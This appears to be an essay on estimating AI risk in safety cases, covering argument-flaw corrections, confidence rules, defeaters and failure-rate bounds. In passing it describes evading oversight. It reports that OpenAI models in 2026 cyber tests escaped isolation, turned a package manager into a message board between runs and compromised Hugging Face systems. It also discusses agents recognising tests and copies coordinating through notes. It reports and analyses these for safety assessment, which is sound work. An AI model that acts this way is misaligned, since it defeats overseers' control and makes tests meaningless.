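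The correction matters most for low scores. A small chance that the argument is flawed would hardly change a reported risk of 10%, but almost any chance of a flaw matters when the reported risk is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues give an example in which the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

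To estimate P(not A), they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and give historical examples of how each can fail:

- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.
- **Model:** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7.
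- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The cloud agent's argument also has a theory, a model and calculations. The theory is that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use, and the model has three barriers that fail separately. The undo tool being on the wrong servers is a failure of the model. If the developer is 99% sure of the theory, 97% sure of the model given the theory, and 99% sure of the calculations, the probability that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 95%.

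Records of past errors give a rough idea of how likely an argument is to contain a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They also cite hospital studies in which about 1 to 2% of drug administrations had a dose error. Neither rate applies directly to a safety case, but both make it hard to believe that a long argument about a new kind of system has only a 1 in a million chance of a serious flaw.

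### Particle colliders

Physicists faced this problem when critics asked whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. The critics feared that collisions would produce a black hole or strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert all surrounding matter into more strangelets. Colliders had no record of such disasters, so physicists looked for similar collisions in nature. Cosmic rays have hit the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with far more energy than any collider can reach, and the Moon and the stars still exist.

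The comparison isn't exact, because a strangelet from a cosmic ray would usually fly off at great speed, whereas a head-on collision in a machine could leave one moving slowly enough to react with the matter around it. In a 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, in the United States, physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that collide in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets from those collisions, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The physicists concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

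The argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The probability of disaster given an error would then have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million to add less than 2 in a billion to the total probability of disaster.

The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if planets were often destroyed in this way, anyone able to ask the question would be living on one that had survived. After correcting for this effect, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. The flaw therefore did not mean that the collider was dangerous, but the physicists had not known that when they switched it on.

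In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used three arguments in sequence for the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva. First, according to several physical theories, tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, black holes would have to be able to shed their electric charge for those from a collider to be dangerous while natural ones were harmless, and known physics makes shedding charge unlikely. Third, if they could shed their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each later argument covers some of the risk that the previous one is wrong.

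The same approach would help the cloud agent's developer. A hard cap on the agent's changes, at 5% of the servers per day, would support the safety claim even if the tests had been misleading. If the original argument and the new one each had an independent 5% chance of failing, both would fail only 0.25% of the time. With a risk of 1 in 100 when both fail and 1 in 20,000 otherwise, the total risk would be about 0.75 in 10,000, which is within the risk limit. The developer would have to make sure that the agent couldn't change the cap.

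Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once spoke of a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if their argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and an error had a 1 in a million chance of leading to disaster, the risk would be 1 in 10 billion, which is more than 10³⁰ times Mangano's figure. A number like 10⁻⁴⁰ may correctly state what the theory implies, but it can't be an overall estimate of the risk.

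### Is P(X|not A) just a guess?

One objection to the formula is that nobody knows P(X|not A). Ord and colleagues accept that it is the hardest part to estimate and that for the CERN collider "we really have very little idea" of its value. If most of the final score comes from a guess at this value, the developer may seem to have gained nothing by calculating the rest carefully.

A decision may only require knowing whether a risk score is above or below a certain value. For the CERN collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the added risk from a flawed safety argument could be no more than about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without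 a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not settle whether the collider was safe.

For the cloud agent, with a calculated risk of 1 in 20,000 and a 5% chance of a flaw, the corresponding value is about 1 in 950 per year. If only the undo tool fails, the risk is 1 in 2,000 and the developer stays within the limit. If the checks also fail, the risk can reach 1 in 20, far above the limit. The developer can therefore ask how likely one fault is to disable both safeguards, which is more useful than guessing P(X|not A).

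Another reply is that rough probabilities are unavoidable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the 1986 launch. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people who have to decide must use imprecise and contested expert estimates. This is a good reason to make a guess, but it doesn't make the guess accurate. But leaving P(X|not A) out of the calculation amounts to treating the risk from a flawed argument as zero.

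Ord and colleagues agree that extra uncertainty can in general lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when P(X|A) is extremely small, practically any other value is higher. They also consider the worry that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to. This answer works for pencils but is less help with colliders or AI agents, where the size of the guess matters because people have proposed specific ways that a disaster could happen.

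Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should take reports at face value, a reported risk of one in a billion would rise to about one in 10 million.

### The filters that did not run

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its assumptions had failed. The company screens conversations with programs called classifiers to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers did not run for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors lacked adequate screening.

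A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the failure. In its February 2026 risk report, published while the gap was open, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company was mistaken about where the filters ran, though they may have worked as well as it believed wherever they did run.

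Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, but it depends on a new assumption, that Sonnet 5 missed very little.

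The company nevertheless revised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". The change applied to chemical and biological weapons of known types, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the disclosure. In Ord and colleagues' terms, the search for misuse is evidence about how much harm followed from the flaw, and the discovery of the flaw is evidence that such flaws are more common than the company had thought. Anthropic likewise said there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Outsiders cannot tell from the two ratings whether the company's risk estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

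### Where the system ends

All of this assumes that the developer can say which system the score describes. Engineers first draw a system boundary around the parts they are responsible for, and everything else is the environment. Long points out that too small a boundary leaves out some risks, while too large a boundary makes the engineers answer for things they can't control. He argues that applying this kind of safety engineering to advanced AI soon raises unsolved scientific problems about what an agent is.

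DeepMind's reviewers could not tell whether the safety case covered only the language model or also its memory, its tools and the software that runs it. The developer can fix that with a clearer description. The system's boundary was harder to define in 2026, when OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, recounts that they turned a package manager, a system for distributing software, into a message board and shared discoveries between test runs that were supposed to be independent. They then compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Autio asks whether the agent was the model, a single running copy, a copy with its memory and tools, or the whole group.

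The risk calculation depends on whether copies of a system can influence each other. Suppose a developer runs 50 copies of the cloud agent and scores each one separately. If the copies leave notes for each other, one bad idea can spread to all 50, and they may make the same harmful change on the same day. The developer would then have to score the group, and testing a single copy would provide little evidence about the group's risk.

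Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. That may be true of a model that can find its own way out of the system its developer described. The cloud agent is an easier case as long as its permissions hold, because the developer can draw the boundary around everything the agent can change and treat the score as invalid if a new route out appears. But the developer has to know every route, and could easily overlook one such as a package manager.

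## The score and the confidence placed in it

Suppose an engineer is 80% confident that the cloud agent's yearly chance of causing a billion-dollar outage is below 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 10,000 figure describes the agent and the network, so adding a safeguard would lower it. The 80% depends on the evidence for the claim and would fall if someone found a mistake in the test logs, even though the network would be no more dangerous than before.

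Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecast. If 1 in 20 of a forecaster's past predictions of all-day sun were wrong, she can be 95% confident when she predicts it for tomorrow. The developer of a novel system has no such record of earlier claims, so its confidence has to come from judging the argument and the evidence. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expected expert judgement to remain important because people can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty.

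A developer can raise confidence by weakening the claim. An engineer might be 80% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 and 95% confident that it is below 1 in 1,000. Neither percentage means much without its claim, and the weaker claim doesn't show that the agent meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. Confidence in a claim also doesn't indicate how high the risk is if the claim is false, so Ord and colleagues' formula requires a separate estimate for that case.

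In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) advise developers who need a figure for the risk to put it inside the claim and argue for it there. The claim can also include a confidence level, as in an example from their earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020): 95% confidence that a system is more than 99.9% reliable. An assessor must still judge how far to trust that whole statement, because the 95% may come from a statistical calculation with a false assumption.

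### Soundness before numbers

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, the assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound and considers probability last. At each step of the argument, the smaller claims must guarantee the larger one, and the evidence must be good enough that no credible new information would change the decision.

Most steps in an argument need a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the reasoning to work. If a developer argues that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with each hazard on a list, the side-claim is that the list is complete. The cloud agent developer's unwritten assumption that the undo tool works during an outage was also a side-claim.

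Bloomfield and Rushby are strict because a merely suggestive step leaves a gap that may hide a safety flaw. But they wrote mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls, and they consider it essential to understand almost completely how a system works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well. Barrett and colleagues, who applied the method to AI, also accept steps that only make a conclusion credible, provided those steps pass a threshold set in advance. This makes the method usable but gives up some of the protection strictness was meant to provide.

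### How much the evidence adds

Test logs record what happened in tests, but the developer needs a claim about real use. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish "something measured" (the agent made no harmful company-wide change in 5,000 test tasks) from "something useful" (it will make fewer than one such change in 20 years of work).

They show how the link can fail with a case from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, so the fuselage seemed to need the armour more. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the figures covered only planes that had survived. Planes with badly damaged engines had not come back, so the engine needed the armour. The cloud agent's developer would make a similar mistake if it discarded every test in which the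 simulated network crashed.

Even relevant evidence may add little. Let C be the useful claim and E the evidence. The probability of the claim given the evidence, P(C|E), can be high just because the assessor already believed the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore measure the change in belief, for instance with a formula from the economist John Maynard Keynes:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C|E) / P(C)].

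For an assessor who goes from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), the measure is log₁₀(0.9/0.5), or 0.26. For one who goes from 0.89 to 0.9, it is only 0.005, even though both assessors end up equally confident.

Bloomfield and Rushby call 0.26 "rather lukewarm". But from a neutral start, even complete certainty would give only log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, so Keynes's formula barely separates good evidence from excellent evidence. They also describe a measure from the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, which does this better:

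Good(C, E) = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)].

Good's measure equals the change in the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Raising confidence in a claim from 0.5 to 0.9 gives 0.95, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 gives 2.0. To use the measure, the assessor has to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a safe agent would pass the developer's tests 99% of the time, and an unsafe agent that recognises tests would pass them 90% of the time. Good's measure is then log₁₀ 1.1, or 0.04, so a perfect test result provides almost no evidence that the agent is safe.

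More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much either. Suppose the assessor is 70% confident after the first batch. If a safe agent would pass a second batch 99% of the time and an unsafe one 95% of the time, another pass would raise confidence only to 71%. If engineers instead secretly replayed the agent's real requests on a copy of the network, a check that a safe agent would pass 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, a pass would raise confidence to 92%. Bloomfield and Rushby derive the general rule that new evidence is most useful when it would be unlikely given the old evidence alone but likely if the claim were also true.

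### Defeaters and residual doubts

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence against the claim, such as a harmful change that the developer missed in the logs. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a fault in the software that recorded the tests. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as a finding that the agent detected it was being tested.

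In Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The developer can refute the defeater, or fix the system or the argument. The developer can also accept the defeater as a residual doubt, but only after showing that the resulting risk is small. Minor doubts can add up, just as low-risk scenarios can. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten doubts of one kind might be acceptable where 100 would not be.

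Some teams count the defeaters, or doubts about the safety case, that they have resolved. A count of 5|7 means that a team has resolved five of the seven defeaters it found. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, point out that the count doesn't define how much confidence grows with each resolved defeater. A team could get from 5|7 to 25|27 by adding and resolving 20 trivial doubts, with the two serious ones still open.

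The people who wrote a safety case may also be poor at finding its defeaters, because they want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend having other people attack it. They cite an outside review that found a risk of inadvertent launch in a missile defence system.

Barrett and colleagues had more trouble with residual doubts about novel harms. Their example is a safety case for a model that criminals might use in cyberattacks. Developers can't test whether a model would help with a type of attack that nobody has invented, so the case relies on detecting new attacks and taking the model offline quickly. If detection might be too slow, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the resulting risk, which depends on how much damage an unknown attack would do in the meantime. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that society could withstand and recover from such attacks. That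 argument may be easier to make, but it still requires some idea of how large the attacks would be.

### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Once the argument is sound, an assessor can estimate confidence in each piece of evidence and work upwards. Suppose claim C follows from two subclaims, A and B. If both are true then C is true, so confidence in C should be at least P(A and B). By the definition of conditional probability,

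P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A).

If A and B are independent, P(B|A) equals P(B), so the assessor can use the product rule and multiply the two confidences.

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the ways the support can fail. Doubt is 1 minus confidence. The chance that at least one subclaim is false can't exceed the sum of the doubts, so

P(A and B) ≥ 1 − [doubt(A) + doubt(B)].

The two sides are equal if A and B are never both false. With 90% confidence in each subclaim, the product rule gives 81% confidence in both, and the sum of doubts gives at least 80%. The sum of doubts holds however the subclaims are related, so only the product rule assumes independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that both rules do.

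They applied the rules to the part of the cyberattack case about taking the model offline. The claim is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and withdraw the model within seven days. Its subclaims are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that staff update the safety case within the next five days, and that the model goes offline within one more day. The confidences in these subclaims, chosen for illustration, are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and their product is 0.432. The doubts are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.7, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of at least 0.3 in the claim.

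These figures leave out the side-claims, such as the claim that a rehearsed shutdown is representative of a real emergency. Including them lowers confidence in the three subclaims to 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56, and the product falls to about 0.22. The doubts now add up to more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives a minimum confidence of zero. That minimum is consistent with any level of confidence in the claim, so it isn't evidence that the claim is false.

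### Why 95% overall takes 99.3% in each part

Barrett and colleagues then calculated how confident one must be in each component of the seven-day claim to be 95% confident in the whole. The claim has seven components: three items of evidence, a side-claim for each, and a side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay. If every component has the same confidence p, the product rule requires p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, seven equal doubts must add up to 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929. Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence under either rule.

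A full safety case has many more components. With 100, each would need about 99.95% confidence to reach 95% overall. The cloud agent's developer would need overall confidence above about 99.5%, because the calculated risk of 1 in 20,000 meets the limit only if the chance of a flawed argument is below about 0.5%. Even with seven components, that means 99.93% confidence in each. It is hard to imagine what evidence about an AI agent's behaviour would justify 99.93% rather than 99%.

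The 99.3% figure depends little on the assumption of independence, because the two rules give almost the same result when confidence is high. Strong positive dependence would lower it, however. If the seven components always held or failed together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Some dependence is likely here because the same staff and budget may support all three stages.

The result depends more on treating every component as necessary. Suppose monitoring takes two days to detect an attack, but staff update the safety case in three. The model could still go offline within six days, even though the claim about monitoring was false. The product is the probability that every separate deadline is met, so it understates confidence in the seven-day claim.

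The rules also penalise thoroughness, because writing down another assumption lowers the result and deleting part of the argument raises it. By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). They still endorse multiplication for this seven-day claim because its stages form a sequence. The confidence that staff update the case in time assumes detection, so it is P(B|A), and multiplying it by P(A), the confidence in detection, is exact even if the stages are not independent.

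### Two arguments for one claim

Confidence can rise when a developer has several arguments for the same claim and any one of them would be enough. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, compare it to running two different versions of a program, so that one can work when the other fails. They studied the combination of testing and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each statement depends on others.

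If the legs of the argument fail independently, the combined doubt is the product of the doubts in each leg. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers are 95% confident from testing that a program contains no unreachable code, and 90% confident from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this 99.5% by 90%, their confidence that the legs are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which makes no sense, because a second analysis doesn't make the tests worse. If the legs turn out to be dependent, the engineers still have the 95% from testing, so a better estimate is 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

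Shared assumptions can remove most of the gain. A program and the answers used to mark its tests may both come from the same specification, and if that is wrong, a faulty program can pass. For the cloud agent, the argument from tests and the argument from a hard cap on its changes would both fail only 0.25% of the time if their 5% chances of failing were independent. But suppose both rely on the same list of the company's servers, with a 2% chance that the list is badly incomplete. Each argument then has a shared 2% chance of failing and about a 3% chance of failing for its own reasons. The chance that both fail is

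0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021,

or eight times as high. With the other figures unchanged, the agent's total risk rises from 0.75 to about 2.6 in 10,000, well over the limit. A third argument that used the same list couldn't bring the doubt below 2%.

The way claims fit together can matter more than the confidence in each. Here are the results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8:

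| How the subclaims support the main claim | Relationship | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must hold | Unknown | 1 − (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) | At least 30% |
| All three must hold | Independent | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 | 43.2% |
| Any one is enough | Unknown | The highest of the three | At least 90% |
| Any one is enough | Independent | 1 − (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2) | 99.2% |

### The NASA critique

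In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA's Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that treat disbelief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages. Supporters usually defended a method with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then looked for variations that gave implausible answers. They found such variations for nine of the 12 methods.

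Graydon and Holloway tested one method on an argument that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list. When they cut the confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. In another test, they combined many strong subclaims with one very weak one, and the overall result stayed high. Averaging has the same fault, since 19 subclaims with 99% confidence and one with 10% have an average of about 95%.

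Averages also depend on how the assessor divides the argument into subclaims. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the assessor splits the stronger one into ten parts and gives each part 95%, the average rises to 90.9% without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because it checks soundness first. An assessor would reject an argument containing a subclaim held with 10% confidence before calculating anything. They also multiply by confidence in the side-claim, so a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete would reduce confidence in safety to nearly zero. They consider the splitting example contrived, since a tenth of a test campaign should give less confidence than the whole campaign.

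The soundness check deals with the extreme cases, but less obvious ones remain. Suppose an assessor accepts 20 subclaims as true, 19 of them with 99% confidence and one with 80%. When subclaims cover separate situations, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence levels, with weights if necessary, which gives 98% here. This figure is right if only one of the 20 situations will arise and each is equally likely. But if the claim is that the agent can handle all 20, confidence can't be higher than 80%.

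Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some interviewees doubted that a single number could capture detailed qualitative evidence. Verbal estimates can also be ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant.

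The better reason to use the numbers is that estimating them exposes weak points. Bloomfield and Rushby said that the absolute values from their original rules had little significance and were useful mainly for comparing arguments or parts of an argument. Barrett and colleagues used a panel of language models to estimate how likely some defeaters were to be true. They also found reliable figures hard to get, but thought that trying to get them could improve a safety case.

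In their seven-day claim, for example, leaving out the side-claims, raising confidence in the monitoring from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the product from 0.432 to 0.648. Making the safety-case update completely certain would increase it only to 0.48. The developer should therefore improve the monitoring first, even if the 0.6 were really 0.5 or 0.7. Using the 0.648 to decide whether to release the model is harder to justify. Graydon and Holloway concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system, and the worked examples in Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method don't provide that validation.

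## Estimating failure rates when no failures have been seen

Suppose the cloud agent has completed 5,000 test tasks without making a harmful company-wide change. Its observed failure rate is zero, but it could still fail. A clean record only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and a very low limit requires a very long record.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a single trial ends in failure. If p is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

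(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three gives about 3/n as the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures. If the true rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing n clean trials in a row. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the tests, so it may not be 95%.

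For the cloud agent, 5,000 clean tasks give a limit of 6 in 10,000. If each task involves one change and the agent makes 100,000 changes a year, that still allows 60 harmful changes a year. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks with no failures, or about 474,000 with one, and even then the agent could make one harmful change a year. The developer's calculation assumed a 1 in 20 chance of a harmful change per year, which is about 1 in 2 million per change. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take 6 million clean tasks, equal to 60 years of the agent's normal work.

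### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers can have good reasons to require a failure rate that they have no way to measure. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate, or about 340,000 years. The limit is still reasonable, because even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993).

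Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units, the average wait would still be 114 years, and test budgets for such expensive systems rarely covered more than ten units.

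Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight computer's requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

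The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and to be sure that it hasn't, engineers have to run the program for another long period without failures.

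The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. The system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same run, which would happen about 3 times in a trillion runs if they failed independently. At one run per second, that is about 1 failure per 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the rate could be as high as 1 failure per 100 hours.

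John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every team, so if one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too. Using separate teams therefore improves reliability, but by less than one would calculate by multiplying the versions' failure probabilities.

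Tests can reveal that versions often fail together, but they can't show that joint failures are rare enough. If two versions failed together on average once every 10 million hours, a 100-year test would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. The cloud agent's developer would face the same difficulty if it used several AI models to check each other's work and multiplied their error rates.

### Even odds of another clean year

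Littlewood and Strigini ask how long a system that hasn't failed yet is likely to keep going. They assume a constant but unknown failure rate λ and an observer who starts with no idea what it is, treating every value as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, each value of λ is plausible in proportion to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over all these values gives

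P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is one half. After a year without a failure, the odds of a second such year are therefore only even, and the observer can be 95% confident of no failure for only the next 19 days. The same arithmetic applies to incident-free deployment of an AI model, which the evaluation organisation METR has counted as evidence in its reviews.

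Assuming that every rate is equally plausible gives very little weight to very low rates, so the assumption is less neutral than it sounds. An engineer with good reasons to expect a low rate can justify better odds, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons and not from the failure-free record. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

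Software reliability can still be measured at modest levels. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that ignoring this possibility may mean missing chances to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli describe an exception to their conclusion. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. They add that slow systems usually need more time per input, and that someone has to check whether each answer is right.

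### Asking less of each part

Designers can also avoid needing any single part to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines cited by Littlewood and Strigini did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower risk must have other, separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is a large but feasible test.

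The cloud agent's developer could do something similar. Two of the three figures in its calculation can be tested with few trials. If the automatic checks catch all of 300 planted harmful changes, the upper limit on their miss rate is 1 in 100, and 30 successful recovery drills would support a 1 in 10 failure rate for the undo step. The agent's own failure rate is hard to test because it needs 6 million trials.

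The developer could therefore rely more on the safeguards. Suppose it plants 30,000 harmful changes in a copy of the network, and none gets past both the checks and the undo tool. The 95% upper limit on the safeguards' joint failure rate is then 1 in 10,000. Even if the agent made one harmful change a year, the yearly risk would still be within the limit of 1 in 10,000, so 300,000 clean trials of the agent would be enough. The two 95% limits hold together with at least 90% confidence.

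Testing the safeguards together also removes the need to assume that they fail independently. A test on a realistic copy of the network would have immediately shown that the undo tool ran on the servers that the bad change took down. The method's weakness is that the planted changes have to resemble the ones the agent would make.

The civil aviation certification guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini discuss set no numerical limit for software errors, because their writers did not trust any available method for estimating how likely such errors are. The guidelines ask instead for good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good practice makes software better but say that it falls far short of demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion.

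### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine a failure-free test record with other evidence, such as how carefully the system was designed. They normally require a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing starts. Hardly anyone has beliefs that detailed. An assessor who chooses a distribution for convenience adds unjustified assumptions, which can determine the result when the data contain no failures.

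In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many prior distributions fit that statement. The assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion after the test results, and reports that conclusion. Bishop and colleagues took this approach in a 2011 paper on software dependability, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to self-driving cars.

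In one example, a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. Its engineers have aimed for a rate 100 times lower. Before any road tests, the assessor is 90% confident that they have achieved it, and has no view about how high the rate is if they haven't.

The worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the engineers' goal and the other 10% just above the human rate. Cars that only just miss the human standard are the hardest unsafe cars to detect, because they produce clean records nearly as often as safe ones do. Let h be the human rate, g the goal and θ the prior confidence. After n miles without a death, the odds that the cars are safe are

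θ/(1 − θ) × e^((h − g)n).

To raise confidence from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to 95% (odds of 19 to 1), the clean miles must multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11. Since h − g is 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, n = ln(2.11)/(1.079 × 10⁻⁸), which is about 69 million miles. The rule of three would require 275 million.

With only 10% prior confidence, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the miles must multiply them by 171. That takes 476 million miles, far more than the rule of three requires. The two methods call for the same mileage when the prior confidence is about 50%. Above that, the conservative method requires less, and a strong prior can reduce the driving by three-quarters.

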